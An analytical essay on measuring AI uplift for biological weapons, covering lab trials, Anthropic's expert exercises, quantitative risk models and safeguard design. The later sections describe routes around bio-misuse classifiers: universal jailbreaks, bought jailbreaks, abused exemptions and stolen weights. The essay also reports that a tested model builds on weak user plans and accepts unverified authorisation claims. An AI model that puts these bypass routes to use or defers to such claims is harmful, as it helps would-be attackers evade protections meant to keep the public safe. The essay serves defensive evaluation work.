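| Core sequence, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, forecast by subject experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
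| Routine cell culture, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people finished the core sequence, which is far too few to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a more than twofold increase. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is best read as "no large effect seen", which is weaker evidence of safety than the headline comparison suggests.

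Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this pooled analysis after completion rates turned out to be low, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

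The trial represents an unusual adversary, a beginner with free use of a fully equipped laboratory. Participants didn't have to buy anything, set up equipment or hide what they were doing. The researchers also simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to complete a whole project. A real novice would face all of these obstacles, and AI might help with some of them. The trial therefore probably overstates how often novices would succeed, but we can't tell from it whether it overstates or understates what AI would add.

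### Why written and laboratory results diverge

The researchers had chosen the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet those scores predicted little about what happened in the laboratory.

Part of the explanation is that experts write benchmark questions. The questions already contain the right technical terms and relevant details, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, participants could get good step-by-step instructions for cell culture. They struggled with another task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate.

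Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them cleanly. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI access became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These findings support the view that tacit knowledge limits how much a chatbot can help a beginner, but they also show that experts are poor at predicting where the limit lies. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. The other tasks in the core sequence proved much harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. A threat model that assumes a lack of tacit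 knowledge will stop novices at a particular step therefore needs evidence about that step, because specialists can overestimate or underestimate its difficulty.

Unskilled use of the models may also have contributed. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often have been the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, so more use alone is unlikely to close the gap.

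Scoring further widens the gap between written and physical tests. A written plan earns marks for each correct part, but a physical attempt can fail because of one mistake. Someone who gets each of ten essential steps right 80% of the time would score about 80% on paper, yet would complete all ten on the first try only 11% of the time. In the laboratory, though, people can often see that a step has failed and repeat it. The Active Site participants could make as many attempts as they wanted within the eight weeks, and an adversary with more time could make more.

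### Experts and Anthropic's CB-2 decisions

A laboratory trial of novices reveals little about CB-2, so Anthropic has relied mainly on exercises with scientists. The table gives the main results for four models released in 2026. The last row comes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2; nobody gave a 4 |
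| Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol | An average of 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18 |
| Mythos 5 | Three generalist and three specialist teams, all using the model, solved a defensive problem | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Mythos 5 | Five three-person teams planned a catastrophic scenario | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5.1 | Three generalist and two specialist teams solved the same defensive problem | Specialists came out slightly ahead |
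| Mythos 5.2 | Teams tackled two new problems, with 16 participants on each | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

On the rating scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights few experts could provide. Anthropic set a clear rule for Mythos Preview, which was to treat 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. However, it wrote that rule for the threshold's earlier wording, and it reported the Mythos 5.1 ratings on the same scale without restating the rule. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that readers can't tell what result would have changed the decision.

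The ratings also depend on who gives them. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, replacing one person could change the overall impression of the model.

The protocol trial was more objective, because graders checked each submission for 18 specific mistakes, any one of which would guarantee failure. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. But participants using the still older Opus 4.5 did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6. The Opus 4.5 and 4.6 groups each had ten members and 16 hours of working time, though the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. This one-mistake difference in favor of the older model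 suggests that some of the improvement with Mythos Preview could also be due to chance or the conditions of the trial.

The exercise with generalist and specialist teams comes closest to testing what CB-2 describes. It measures whether a specialist still adds anything once everyone has AI. It can't measure uplift, because every team had the model. With Mythos 5, specialists appeared to add nothing, and Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence pointing towards CB-2. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

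Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. With Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams were slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The true difference could be small and favor either group, or it could be large enough to matter but hidden by noise.

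Changing the problem makes it harder to track progress between models. Graders estimated that the work in the Mythos 5.2 exercise would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 72.5 days for Mythos 5. The teams were working on different problems, so the lower figure doesn't show that the newer model helped less. On the new problems, the equivalent estimate for the less capable Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

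Anthropic's case against CB-2 rests less on these scores than on the kinds of mistakes the models make. Anthropic lists four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1:

- It rarely produces ideas that reviewers consider new.
- It builds on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it.
- It occasionally misrepresents what published research found.
- It states guesses with too much confidence and ignores practical constraints such as limited staff.

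Users who knew how to challenge the model caught many of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward. This is the best argument for the company's conclusion, because a model does not replace specialists if only they can catch its mistakes.

The argument has two weak points. First, testers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the released one, which it says modestly reduces its confidence. Second, Anthropic had written of Mythos 5 that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". A team needs to replace only the expertise it lacks, so a model that is weak on average could still be enough for a particular team.

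### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but found the evidence thin. It estimated that the human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and warned that slow, subjective tests will become impractical as models improve. Anthropic used larger groups for Mythos 5.2, which partly addresses the first concern but not the second, since larger exercises take even more effort.

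The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which models analyse and design biological sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. Each model attempt was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that models process), which the reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. At the reviewers' wage figures of $150 to $250 an hour, the ratio would be six to fifteen times if participants used all their time.

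Testers should set the budget from the threat model rather than aim for equal spending, and report how performance changes as they raise it. Anthropic's example of a CB-2 team has millions of dollars and would almost certainly spend more than $50. A budget set this way would probably not have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.1, which had already matched the best human participants on the task. Anthropic rejected CB-2 because of weaknesses in judgement and originality that the test doesn't measure.

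The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. Outside specialists helped run and grade some of the exercises, but that is different from reviewing all the evidence and publishing a view on whether it supports the conclusions. Such a review matters more when a decision depends on expert judgement, because readers then have no score to check.

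### Stand-in tasks, paid volunteers and ageing results

Responsible testers don't ask people to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute task. Anthropic gives this as one reason it is unsure how much its models would help in practice. It also cites doubts about who the adversaries are and disagreement among experts over tacit knowledge. A harmless task can require the same manual skills as a dangerous one, but it leaves out the danger, the secrecy and the difficulty of getting materials, so it probably makes success look easier than it would be.

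A poorly scored substitute test can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Anthropic plans to retire one automated design test because its grading may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not. On another test, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the older Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points on the rubric, and did not believe the newer model was less capable. If that explanation is right, the score partly measures how thoroughly a model writes out its answers.

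Many automated tests have also become so easy that they can't separate the leading models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, human experts average 22.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 went from three points behind Opus 5 to four points ahead, so the gap between them can't show which model is more dangerous. Such tests can still confirm that a weaker model, perhaps one a developer wants to release openly, remains below the level of concern.

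Laboratory trials have the opposite problem. Their results are informative but arrive slowly. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By the end of that year, the leading developers had released several stronger generations of models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is better used as a baseline. Repeating the trial with current models would be more valuable than designing a new one, because it would show whether the gap between the groups is growing.

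Recruiting realistic participants may be the hardest problem. The Active Site volunteers earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They could not study at home or ask anyone for advice. A committed adversary could do both, and might keep trying for a year. But the volunteers had no reason to fear arrest, and the organisers had made sure they were available and could follow written protocols. These differences affect both groups in a trial, so they distort the absolute success rates more than the comparison between the groups. They would also distort the comparison if determined people benefit more from AI than paid volunteers do.

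### Agents connected to biological tools

AI agents complicate the design of uplift trials because an agent may do most of the work no matter who uses it. Anthropic tested this during the Mythos Preview protocol trial by having the model attempt the task five times as an agent, without a human participant. The agent's protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists who used the model, so the biologists' training made no measurable difference.

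This matters for the choice between novices and experts. If an agent writes an equally good protocol for anyone, a novice could start with one that previously required a biologist with AI help. Five runs are too few to be sure, and each protocol still had three to five mistakes that would have made it fail. A novice would be less able than a biologist to find and correct those mistakes during physical work, so experts' advantage may be shifting from writing the protocol to checking it.

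Agents can also reduce the need for skill with biological design tools. In the sequence-design test, Mythos 5.1 wrote and ran its own analysis. Its average score was above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. A biotechnology company had recruited the participants from the top of the US job market. In a related test on altered proteins used in gene therapy, Mythos 5.1 predicted better by reasoning alone than a simple application of a specialised protein model. Anthropic describes strong performance on such tests as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design something new, because a prediction made on a computer still has to work in a laboratory.

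A trial of agents should therefore compare at least three arrangements: people with the biological tools alone, people with an agent that can operate those tools, and the agent working by itself. The tools alone may be useless to a novice, so nearly all the benefit would come from the agent. An expert who already uses the tools may mainly save time with the agent. Testing only the agent would miss this difference. The trial should also include novices as well as experts, because novices' abilities change most.

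The choice of participants also needs to change. Scale AI and SecureBio gave their agent-based tasks only to people who could already program, a sensible precaution if the work required code. But an agent that writes its own code could make that skill unnecessary, and only a trial that includes people who can't program could test whether it does.

Automated laboratory equipment would extend the same problem to physical work. Hong and colleagues note that their results don't estimate what would happen if users combined language models with tools that automate laboratory procedures. Participants in a trial of that combination would need less manual skill, so the trial would have to measure whether they can tell when a machine has done something wrong.

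## Turning the threat model into a risk estimate

An uplift trial can show how many more people complete a task with AI. Whoever decides on safeguards also needs to know how much likelier an attack becomes, and how many people it might kill. The basic calculation multiplies four terms:

expected annual harm = potential adversaries × chance that each one tries that year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

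An analyst does this for each type of adversary, adds up the results, then does the same with AI included. The difference between the two totals is AI's contribution. AI could change any of the terms, but the evidence is far better for some than for others.

| Term | How AI could change it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Potential adversaries | Make an attempt affordable for more people | Education and wealth statistics |
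| Chance that each tries | Make success look more likely, or draw attention to the idea | A handful of past cases, and whatever intelligence agencies know |
| Chance of success | Stand in for missing skills and planning ability | Uplift trials and expert opinion |
| Harm | Make a worse weapon possible | Records of natural epidemics |

A test score helps with only part of the third row, because laboratory trials don't test whether someone can get equipment or avoid detection. Benchmarks leave out both of these and the human user as well.

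### The GovAI estimate

Righetti, writing for the non-profit GovAI, published a full set of inputs for one threat, in which a lone actor or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He gives separate probabilities for succeeding at the laboratory work, succeeding at all the practical work outside it, and a release growing into an epidemic.

His AI scenario assumes that a model has passed two tests. In one, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. The scenario leaves out new safeguards because it is meant to show what they would be worth. Arrows mark the inputs that change.

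| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

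Righetti's summary tables label the practical-success row as the share of people "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses that row as a success rate. One table also has 33% where others have 26%.

With these inputs, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. These death figures are averages over possible futures. In nearly every year nobody would die, but roughly once a century an epidemic might kill millions.

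Even as averages, the death figures are probably too low. Righetti calls them expected deaths, which would be a mean, but they are medians from 100,000 simulations. The simulations include a few enormous epidemics, which raise the mean well above the median. Multiplying the central inputs directly also gives higher figures, roughly 4,000 deaths without AI and 28,000 with it, about twice the medians.

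Changing the inputs one group at a time shows how much of the increase comes from the laboratory test. These figures come from direct multiplication, so they differ slightly from the simulated ones.

| Inputs changed so far | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success | 0.47% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success as well | 0.69% |
| Willingness to try as well | 1.14% |

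The laboratory test would measure only the first change, which triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase depends on the judgements that AI would also help people with more or less training, and that more people would try if success were easier. Doubling willingness among graduates and other people adds 0.45 percentage points at the end of the table, but would add only 0.04 points if nobody's skills improved. Righetti finds the same interaction with larger changes. For graduates alone, raising laboratory success to 10% leaves annual deaths below 10,000, and raising willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000, but doing both raises them above 100,000.

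Willingness to try can also raise the estimate more than any other input. For people with doctorates, Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million. Using the top of that range instead of the middle would raise the estimated chance of an epidemic without AI to about 1.25%, higher than the central estimate with AI. The number of deaths per epidemic, which ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, is almost as important, and uplift trials cannot narrow the range for either input.

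There is little evidence on willingness. Righetti counts about two cases in thirty years in which a science graduate might have used an epidemic weapon instead if one had been available. By comparison, he finds that publicly listed plots to assassinate US presidents are about ten times as frequent per person. Public records may miss many cases. For one poison, they show about 0.3 US incidents a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

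The estimate also bears on the dispute over whether safeguards should focus first on novices or experts. With the central inputs, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but only about a fifth in the AI scenario. Each side could therefore be right at a different level of AI capability.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the estimate and supplied their own inputs. Their medians put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. These medians give the estimate less support than they seem to, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and reasoning first. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed, and some of their individual ranges didn't overlap at all.

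### What experts forecast, and what happened next

A larger survey avoided that problem by asking people who had not seen the estimate. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The survey is not fully independent of the GovAI estimate, because Righetti helped to write the survey and used its results for several inputs to the estimate.

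Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised that figure for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and for several safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports these medians for the experts:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
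| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed models protected against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The experts thought this combination would cancel most of the added risk. But it includes a ban on open weights for the most advanced models and a law that major economies would all have to pass, so no single developer could reach the 0.4%.

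Most survey participants forecast that AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's results now imply a risk of 1.5%.

That reading is probably wrong. People who thought the milestone was years away may have pictured an AI much more capable than o3, with many other abilities. A later randomised trial by Hong and colleagues found that models with strong benchmark scores gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory.

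Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, measured how that trial changed opinions. Before the results came out, they asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Accidents counted as well as attacks. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged.

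A small change was reasonable, because the trial tested only one term in the calculation. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk. Similarly, with the GovAI inputs, an elevenfold gain for graduates triples the risk.

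Forecasters have therefore underestimated how soon models would pass written tests and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different things. Virologists' predictions for the trial were the least accurate. They expected 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, while superforecasters expected 16%, and only 5.2% did. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to rely on specialists alone for these estimates.

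### Building the calculation from scenarios

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a more general procedure for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Divide each one into the number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI.
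4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that should track AI's effect.
5. Ask experts how each indicator would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Experts give a range and a most likely value for each quantity, read one another's reasoning and then revise. They produce a claim that someone could later check, such as that a model with a certain score creates a 90% chance of annual damage above a stated amount. The weak point is step 5, where experts must convert a test score into a real-world probability, because the laboratory trial called the link between the two into question.

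Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover biological weapons, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where incidents are common enough to supply data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use the same approach to set a common minimum threshold for all developers. They produced illustrative figures for cyber risk, but for biology they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number, and used the model to identify what evidence was missing.

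Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by an "exposure scalar", a term the GovAI estimate lacks, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and potentially higher for open weights. The values are still guesswork, but including the term prevents a developer from applying an estimate for a closed model to an open one.

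### Ratings in words, and whose risk they describe

Developers mostly publish their risk assessments in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known weapons, "very low but not negligible", could mean one in a thousand a year or one in a million. It could also refer to the chance of an attack or to expected deaths. If a developer raised its rating from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether its estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

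Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no similar limit. All twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily see when a company relaxes its standards.

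A risk estimate expressed in words can give more information than a single verdict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how wars between smaller powers could affect terrorism, rates each term of expected harm separately and adds a level of confidence. It describes some increases as "likely or probable" and others as only a "realistic possibility". Readers can see which term the assessment depends on, but not how large the change would be.

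Analysts also need to specify whether a rating describes one model's marginal risk or industry-wide risk, the risk that all models add together. The GovAI estimate comes close to measuring industry-wide risk, since it compares a world where AI has certain capabilities with one where it doesn't.

Righetti's scenario shows how large the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum could be. The annual chance of an epidemic rises by 0.9 percentage points when the first company releases such a model, and later models add little. If the first company argues that its rivals were about to release something similar, the full 0.9 points might not appear in any company's risk report. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". A company can reasonably use marginal risk to decide whether to release its own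 model, but a government needs an estimate of the risk from the whole industry.

### The case against numbers

Critics of numerical estimates have three good arguments. The first is that the events are too rare to test a forecast. We can't tell from the historical record whether Righetti's 0.15% is more accurate than a figure ten times as high. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%, and that forecast couldn't have been proved wrong whether or not an attack happened.

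Second, intent is largely unknown and changes over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. An annual rate taken from a quiet period would have missed that rise. People who want to cause harm also respond to news, to one another and to their own chances of success, so analysts can't model attacks the way they model failures in aircraft parts.

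Third, a number looks more precise than the judgement behind it. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. A headline figure of "0.3%" hides that disagreement, and people will quote it without the range.

The main reply is that a verbal rating requires the same assumptions. Anyone who calls the risk "very low" must have some view of how many people would try and how often they would succeed, and the verbal rating only makes that view harder to find and dispute. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction containing the word "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, so its author learns little from later events.

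This reply is convincing about individual terms but less so about the total. Righetti's published inputs let readers see that willingness to try matters more than the laboratory result, and substitute a different value. The total is a poor basis for a strict limit, because a developer could get under almost any limit by choosing a lower value for willingness. Ratios are more reliable than the total. If Righetti has set willingness ten times too high for every group, correcting it would cut both of his probabilities tenfold, but AI would still multiply the risk by seven.

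Decisions can't depend on ratios alone, since seven times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Broad bands are a reasonable compromise. Murray and colleagues describe an existing scheme for AI risk in which each band spans orders of magnitude. A developer could keep its verbal rating, state which band the rating corresponds to, and give a range for each term used to reach it. The developer would then claim no more precision than the evidence allows, and readers could see whether a change of rating reflected new evidence about the model or a different guess about people.

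## Choosing safeguards to fit the adversary

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains an unusually complete public argument that starts with an adversary and ends with a set of safeguards. It concerns known weapons (CB-1), so the adversary is an individual or small group with modest resources and no specialist training. Anthropic reasons roughly as follows:

1. Making a biological weapon is complex and takes months.
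2. A non-expert would need the model's help throughout, probably with dozens of questions over weeks or months.
3. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or that makes the model's answers worse, is of little use for such a project.
4. The most dangerous jailbreaks are therefore universal ones that work across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact.
5. Safeguards should make those jailbreaks rare and short-lived.

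No filter catches everything, so a developer has to decide which failures to fix first. By this argument, a way around the filter that gets one useful answer and then stops working matters much less than one that keeps working for months.

### From the argument to the safeguards

The main safeguards are classifiers that block, in real time, the information someone would need to carry out the threat. To test whether determined people can get past them, Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants try to get informative answers to eight prohibited biology questions, and Anthropic pays more for methods that work widely. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

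Other safeguards guard against ways around the classifiers. Contractors search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, especially those of organisations exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic vets exempt users by hand. It also protects the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

Anthropic reserves this full set for its more capable models. For weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, it relies mainly on training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing its usage policy, and letting people report problems. It reasons that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if an adversary had full access.

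How large the bounty needs to be also depends on the adversary. Anthropic recognises that the programme could fail if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and its contractors look for black markets where people sell them. An extremist with limited resources is unlikely to outbid a $45,000 reward, but a CB-2 team with millions of dollars could easily do so.

### If a single session is enough

The second step is the weakest. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone. It thinks that someone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from continuing help. If that is wrong, Anthropic says it would have less confidence in its safeguards. It notes that its classifiers also aim to block brief requests, and that many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse, often much worse, though it admits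 that its testing of this effect was limited.

A rough calculation suggests that the same safeguard could be adequate against an adversary who needs constant help and nearly useless against one who needs only a single session. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Suppose the figure is one day in ten and a project lasts 60 days. The first adversary would have help on about six days, at unpredictable times. The second would have a 99.8% chance of at least one suitable day (1 − 0.9⁶⁰), if the days are independent. They probably aren't, because a jailbreak that works today often works tomorrow, and this would lower the chance. The record has also been better than the forecast, since Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in the six months or more before its report.

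The Active Site trial gives some support to the assumption that an adversary would need months of help. Few of its novices completed the core tasks even with eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models, and a single session would probably have helped them less. But Mythos Preview, a later model, could write laboratory protocols about as well alone as with a biologist, though still with critical mistakes. As agents improve, an adversary could get more of the necessary help in one exchange, and Anthropic would then have to give brief jailbreaks a higher priority.

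### Routes to assistance

Anthropic lists eight ways an adversary might get persistent help from a model but redacts one of them. The other seven fall into five categories.

| Route | Main safeguards | Anthropic's judgement | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known jailbreak | Classifiers and rapid fixes | The most likely route, but such jailbreaks are rare | Anyone can use one until the company fixes it |
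| Private jailbreak, found or bought | Bug bounty and searches of black markets | Finding one is plausible; buying one is unlikely | Fixes have taken longer than Anthropic hoped |
| Abused exemption | Vetting, monitoring of exempt users, searches for leaked credentials | Unlikely, though not implausible | The number of exemptions will grow |
| Stolen weights | Security controls | Very difficult for most attackers | Excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed thieves |
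| Seemingly harmless questions | Classifiers with broad coverage | Unlikely | Broad coverage also blocks legitimate work |

The judgement about private jailbreaks relied partly on extensive human testing having found few of them. That evidence became weaker in October, when Anthropic reported in an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that an automated system had beaten the best human bounty entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The comparisons covered eight questions and three generations of biology classifier. The system took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. It should help Anthropic fix weaknesses sooner, but its results also show that human testers had missed a good deal, and a capable adversary might eventually automate the search too. Anthropic says in the same roadmap that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against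 future attackers.

Even a good classifier protects only the traffic it runs on. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own servers and those of Amazon and Google to check that all three block the same content. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a part of Anthropic's operations that the classifiers did not cover.

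Anthropic's decision to give less priority to "offline monitoring", which analyses conversations after they happen, fits its threat model poorly. If a novice must keep asking for months, the pattern of questions over time should be one of the clearest signs of misuse. OpenAI reached a similar view of its Agent product. Anthropic made its decision because the results weren't actionable enough, but it had wanted the monitoring mainly to spot jailbreaks in use, a narrower purpose than finding suspicious customers. The company still investigates accounts, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity it disrupted.

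### Matching safeguards to adversaries

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers a wider range of measures than any one company uses. It groups them by function: limiting what a model knows, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and supporting defences outside AI. The taxonomy gives each measure's limitations but doesn't rate the measures against particular adversaries, so the ratings below are inferences from those limitations. It also leaves out weight security, so the table's row on that measure draws on Anthropic's report.

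| Safeguard | Novice | Expert posing as a researcher | Insider | State programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Jailbreaks can get around it, and retraining can undo it |
| Training-data filtering | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | It removes useful knowledge too, and a model may infer what is missing |
| Classifiers | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | They can miss requests that look harmless and block legitimate ones |
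| Account enforcement | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | Abuse is hard to define without flagging ordinary research |
| Identity checks | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | People can use stolen identities |
| Trusted access | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | The developer must verify credentials and purpose reliably |
| Weight security | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Current controls may not stop skilled insiders or state-backed thieves |
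| DNA synthesis screening | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Databases are incomplete, and not every supplier screens orders |
| Vetting of laboratory staff | None | Partial | Partial | Weak | It can't reliably predict what someone will later intend |
| Export controls | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial | They need international cooperation and do little to contain expertise |

Refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs are the measures that all the Forum's members mention in their frameworks. Both work best against novices, the adversaries the industry usually plans for. In July 2025, the Forum still classed identity checks for AI users as experimental or proposed.

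The Forum recommends several imperfect layers that fail independently. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. That estimate may be about right for a novice who asks openly dangerous questions. But an expert who can make the work look like routine research may get past refusal training, a classifier and an account review for the same reason, so the combined miss rate could stay near one in ten. A developer concerned about experts gains more from a layer that depends on something other than the wording of a request, such as the person's identity or what they order from a DNA supplier.

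An outright refusal also reveals that the safeguard exists, and the Forum warns that malicious users may respond by varying their approach and becoming harder to detect. One experimental alternative is to slow down or degrade the answers without telling the user. This seems unwise in biology, because a legitimate researcher whom the system wrongly flagged might act on a false answer, whereas a refusal would have told them to look elsewhere.

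Refusals do not necessarily improve with each new model. In testing, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. It also accepted unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A model has no good way to check whether someone works at a hospital, which is a strong reason to verify users before the conversation starts and to enforce the result outside the model.

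### When dangerous questions look like research

Expert adversaries are hard to guard against because they may ask the same questions as legitimate scientists. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Similarly, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started with toxic components of snake venom. If two people send identical requests for opposite reasons, no classifier can use the text alone to tell them apart.

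A developer can then block both people, help both, or find out who they are. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked nearly all biology requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still get an answer. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release to everyone by weeks or months.

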